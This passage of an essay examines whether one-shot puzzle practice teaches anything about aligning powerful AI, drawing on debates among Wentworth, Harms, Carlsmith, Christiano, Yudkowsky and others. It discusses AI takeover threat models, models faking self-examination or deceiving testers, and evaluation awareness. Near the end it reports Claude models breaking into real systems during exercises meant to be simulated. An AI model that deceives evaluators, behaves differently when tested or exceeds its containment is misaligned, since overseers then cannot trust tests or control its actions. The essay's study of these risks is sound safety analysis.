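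These sessions show the problem more clearly than they show that practice fixes it. Nine people came to the four-day workshop that Arnold describes in *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* (2024), and two dropped out. The participants thought it was at least as good a use of their time as their usual work, but Arnold believed that nobody had made a major change to a long-term plan, and it was too early to tell whether the new planning habits would last or help. A research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research group, was more enthusiastic after a later workshop. In *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* (2024), he reports finding the same blind spot in his approach to three different levels. He also guesses that the techniques had already saved him days of work, though there is nothing to compare this estimate with.

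None of these studies or reports tests whether practicing one-shot puzzles makes people better at research. A proper test would compare the later work of people who had trained with that of similar people who hadn't. Dmitry Vaintrob, another LessWrong writer, thought some of the discussion around Arnold's exercise had drawn the wrong lesson. He wrote that the more obvious advice for alignment researchers was to "avoid situations where you have to one-shot complicated games" if at all possible, rather than to get better at such puzzles.

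## Does the lesson carry over to aligning AI?

Vaintrob's advice to avoid one-shot problems helps only people who can avoid them, and Wentworth and Lorell built their exercise around one they expect nobody will be able to avoid. The full run of the ball stands for the first time anyone runs an AI so powerful that an alignment failure could be unrecoverable. Partial runs stand for tests on weaker systems, or on systems that can't reach the outside world. The comparison therefore depends on whether such a moment will come and whether earlier tests are as informative as a filmed roll of the ball.

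### What is the first critical try?

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties the first critical try to the point at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, human safety depends on what the AIs choose to do, whereas an earlier attempt by AIs with bad motives would fail.

The point might come when a single AI could take over alone, when several could do it by coordinating, or when many seek power at about the same time without a common plan. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the single-AI case by keeping power spread out and defences strong. But those defences would probably rely on other powerful AIs, which might then coordinate. He adds that more critical tries may follow the first, and that people won't necessarily know when the first is happening. Someone at the ramp, by contrast, knows exactly when the full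 run starts.

Having only one try makes a failure permanent, but not necessarily likely. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a person who is poisoned can't learn from the mistake. People still drink without worrying because poison is so unlikely. At the ramp, the evidence that failure is likely comes from the people who have missed. There is no such record for powerful AI, so the case for worrying has to rest on arguments about why alignment is hard.

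### When more tries don't help

Most engineering relies on iterative design, in which people try something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that humanity probably survives if this works for alignment, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. It might fail because an AI's abilities jump suddenly, or because an AI behaves well to deceive its testers. Both of these cases were already familiar, and most of the essay is about failures that require neither.

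In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but the customers' experience doesn't improve. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, has the same effect. It fixes some problems, but it also rewards whatever the judges overlook, so the remaining problems become harder to see.

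People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works, and shares the plans without asking whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. Running the generator again wouldn't prompt them to ask. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have had to last decades to reveal the harm.

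Wentworth's examples are worse than the ramp in one way, because a failure in them looks like a success. Alison can see when the ball misses the cup, so with ten tries she could move the cup after each miss.

He connected this argument to the ball and cup in October 2025, in a discussion with Max Harms, who has proposed training an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators correct, change or shut it down. Wentworth objected that nobody understands corrigibility well enough to label the training examples correctly. A capable system would learn to predict the labellers' mistakes as well as their sound judgements, and people with the same misunderstanding would miss the resulting faults in testing. Even with plenty of time to iterate, developers might be no better off than if they had one try. To show how far they were from succeeding, Wentworth suggested trying the ball-and-cup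 exercise, noticing how much understanding it takes, and then imagining understanding corrigible AI that well.

Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agreed that building a corrigible superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail, and disputed only that anyone could know it would fail. He imagined starting with an AI about as capable as a thousand fast-thinking people with IQs of 150. It would reason in readable text and be mostly corrigible in situations like those in its training. Specialists would study its internal workings and set traps for it.

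Harms thought a sudden jump in ability might not happen, and that watchful developers might notice one in time. He thought a mostly corrigible AI would help look for its own flaws. He also expected corrigibility to be a simpler target than human values, so sceptical philosophers and researchers could make progress on working out what it means.

Harms then gave rough estimates of the dangers, which he called thinking out loud. He gave a 25% chance that a jump in ability would be fatal, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is or how to measure it. If these are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30, or about 11%.

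The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If a team careful enough to avoid one danger would usually avoid the others too, the chance of success could be as high as 30%. If the dangers tended to occur in different cases, it could fall to zero. The 70% figure matters most, because Wentworth's argument is mainly about confusion. Raising it to 95% would bring the chance of success below 2%.

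In a comment on Harms's post, Wentworth replied that training can reward an AI for text that sounds like the result of searching its own mind for problems, but can't directly reward the search. Faking the search might be easier than doing it. He compared this to the way people, and current models, settle on an answer and then invent an account of how they reached it.

Harms answered with the example of an algebra student. One correct answer might come from cheating or a memorised trick, but a student who passes harder tests under supervision and can explain the principles in an essay probably knows algebra. None of the tests is conclusive, but each is evidence. Wentworth rejected this way of reasoning for practical problems. He believed that when people can't observe what they care about, they measure something easier that they think is related to it, and usually misunderstand the relation.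 The evidence is then as likely to move them in the wrong direction as the right one, he thought, so they would do better to ignore it.

### Is there an exit speed for alignment?

The exercise only partly supports Wentworth's use of it. Robert succeeded without understanding the ramp in detail, and he measured the exit speed indirectly, from pixels in a video. A rule to ignore indirect measurements would have excluded his method.

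Wentworth could fairly answer that Robert understood how the pixels related to the speed and had checked the camera against a falling ball. The important question is then whether alignment has anything like the exit speed, a quantity that people can measure before the critical try and that determines what happens afterwards. Wentworth's reply to Harms suggests that he doubts it. Harms's tests of behaviour are the obvious candidate, but unlike the exit speed, they leave gaps, because they cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

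Researchers can imitate Robert's check to some extent by deliberately giving a model a flaw and seeing whether their tests find it. If they do, the tests can detect that kind of flaw, but they may still miss one that nobody would think to plant. In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's post, Dagon doubted for a related reason that the exercise was a useful metaphor for situations that are harder to film and analyse.

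Thane Ruthenis raised a different problem, that the test itself could be dangerous. He compared Robert's roll to letting an AI's abilities run away and cutting the power just before it starts killing everyone. Wentworth defended the roll as within the rules, but that doesn't answer Ruthenis's point about AI. Stopping the ball is safe because everyone can see where the ramp ends, but nobody knows where the corresponding point is for an AI. A closer equivalent would be a test from low on the ramp, which is safer but may not predict a full roll.

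### Whose first try is it?

In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post, Herb Ingram said he liked the exercise but not the analogy to AI. He wrote that people doing the ramp exercise have a well-understood idealisation and have to realize how far it is from reality. Nobody thinks they have a detailed model of what a powerful AI will do, so they have no equivalent model to trust too much. In his view, most people who aren't worried about AI expect it to allow many tries, as other new technologies have. The exercise can't change their minds, because under its rules participants know they get only one.

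Ingram thought a better puzzle would let people believe they had many tries, then end on the first with a catastrophe they could have foreseen. Nobody in the thread answered him. His objection is good if the aim is to persuade someone that alignment is a one-shot problem. Wentworth's 2022 argument is a partial answer, since it would apply even if developers had many tries. But the ramp doesn't illustrate that argument, because failures on the ramp are obvious.

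Another reader, 1a3orn, applied the metaphor to AI, arguing that if getting a ball into a cup is so hard, an AI probably couldn't build comprehensive nanotechnology on its first attempt either. Ruthenis replied that a superintelligence at least as smart as Robert could choose methods with predictable results. He argued that a success rate of about 5% shows that the right approach exists and that someone can find it.

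Others questioned both sides of this exchange. One commenter noted that Robert relied on data, and that the experiments needed for nanotechnology would take a lot of time and resources. Another reader, omegastick, asked why anyone would worry about a first attempt when people would give an AI as many tries as they could. Ruthenis's reply also applies to alignment researchers, who might find a method like Robert's. But they can't count on having many groups that each get a separate try, as the workshop did.

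### How much can survivable failures teach?

The wider dispute is about how much people can learn before the first critical try. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, often blurred two claims: that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and that nobody can learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first but rejected the second. Researchers could study small models of alignment failures, for example. He worried more that nothing would force developers to solve the problem before going ahead.

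Carlsmith agrees that people can learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe, such as an AI takeover attempt that is caught. He cites the moon landing as a complex task that people got right the first time. He writes that people usually manage this by learning what they need in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. He thinks the main worry about AI is that there may be no such setting, which is a separate claim from having only one try.

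Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, responded that he had never asked people to rely on theory alone. He argued that earlier experience can help and still not be enough. His examples are space probes, which engineers can't reach to repair after launch.

NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could correct mistakes remotely. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

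The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines during the 11-month flight, and exploded. Yudkowsky argues that tests in a vacuum chamber on Earth wouldn't have reproduced the long build-up in zero gravity. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI, but the probe still failed.

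Yudkowsky expects the step from testable AI to superintelligence to be much larger than the step from a NASA laboratory to space. An AI in a safe experiment can't kill everyone, and if it reasons well, it will know that. He compares relying on such an experiment to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching what they do with ten dollars. He also argues that a large project can have only one chance to succeed even when many of its parts can be retried. A founder can redesign a shoe many times, but an ordinary startup that runs out of money doesn't get another chance.

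In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks wrote that the essay hadn't changed his mind. He thinks each new level of AI ability carries some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can lower that risk substantially. How much this work helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He sees his disagreement with Yudkowsky as a matter of degree.

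How much preparation helps depends on the size of each risk and which risks it reduces. In an example with invented numbers, an AI industry that passes through five levels, each with a 10% risk, has a 59% chance of getting through all five. Preparation that halves every risk raises the chance to 77%. But if the last level has a 95% risk and preparation helps only with the first four, the chance rises from about 3% to about 4%. Marks's view is closer to the first case and Yudkowsky's to the second.

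We can't tell from space probes which case is more like AI. Yudkowsky chose examples of failure, and even Viking 1 landed safely on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars and worked for six years before it failed. His examples show that neither testing nor a means of correction always prevents a fatal failure. They don't show how often such failures happen, or how well lessons from weaker AIs will apply to stronger ones.

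The LessWrong user faul_sname suggests that even if developers can't iterate on a complete, powerful AI, they may be able to learn more before the critical try by iterating on its components and the boundaries between them. Harmless substitutes would stand in for the dangerous parts. This is close to Wentworth and Lorell's advice to test the pieces of a system. Testing the boundaries matters too. The Viking 1 update, for example, was meant for the battery but damaged the antenna software. However, a harmless substitute may leave out the behaviour that developers most need to understand.

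### When the system can recognise a test

A ball rolls the same way whether or not anyone films it, but developers can't assume that an AI will behave the same way when it is watched. For its November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

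These percentages don't show whether the model behaves better or worse when it recognises a test. cheema complained that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Robert could have corrected for a camera that always ran 5% fast, but not for one that was wrong by an unknown amount in an unknown direction.

A partial run of the ball is also harmless, because the ball stops at the bottom of the ramp, whereas a partial run of an AI is safe only if the containment works. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were meant to be simulated, because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, which is the kind of learning from survivable failures that Marks has in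 mind. But the people running the exercises had thought that nothing outside the simulation was at risk.
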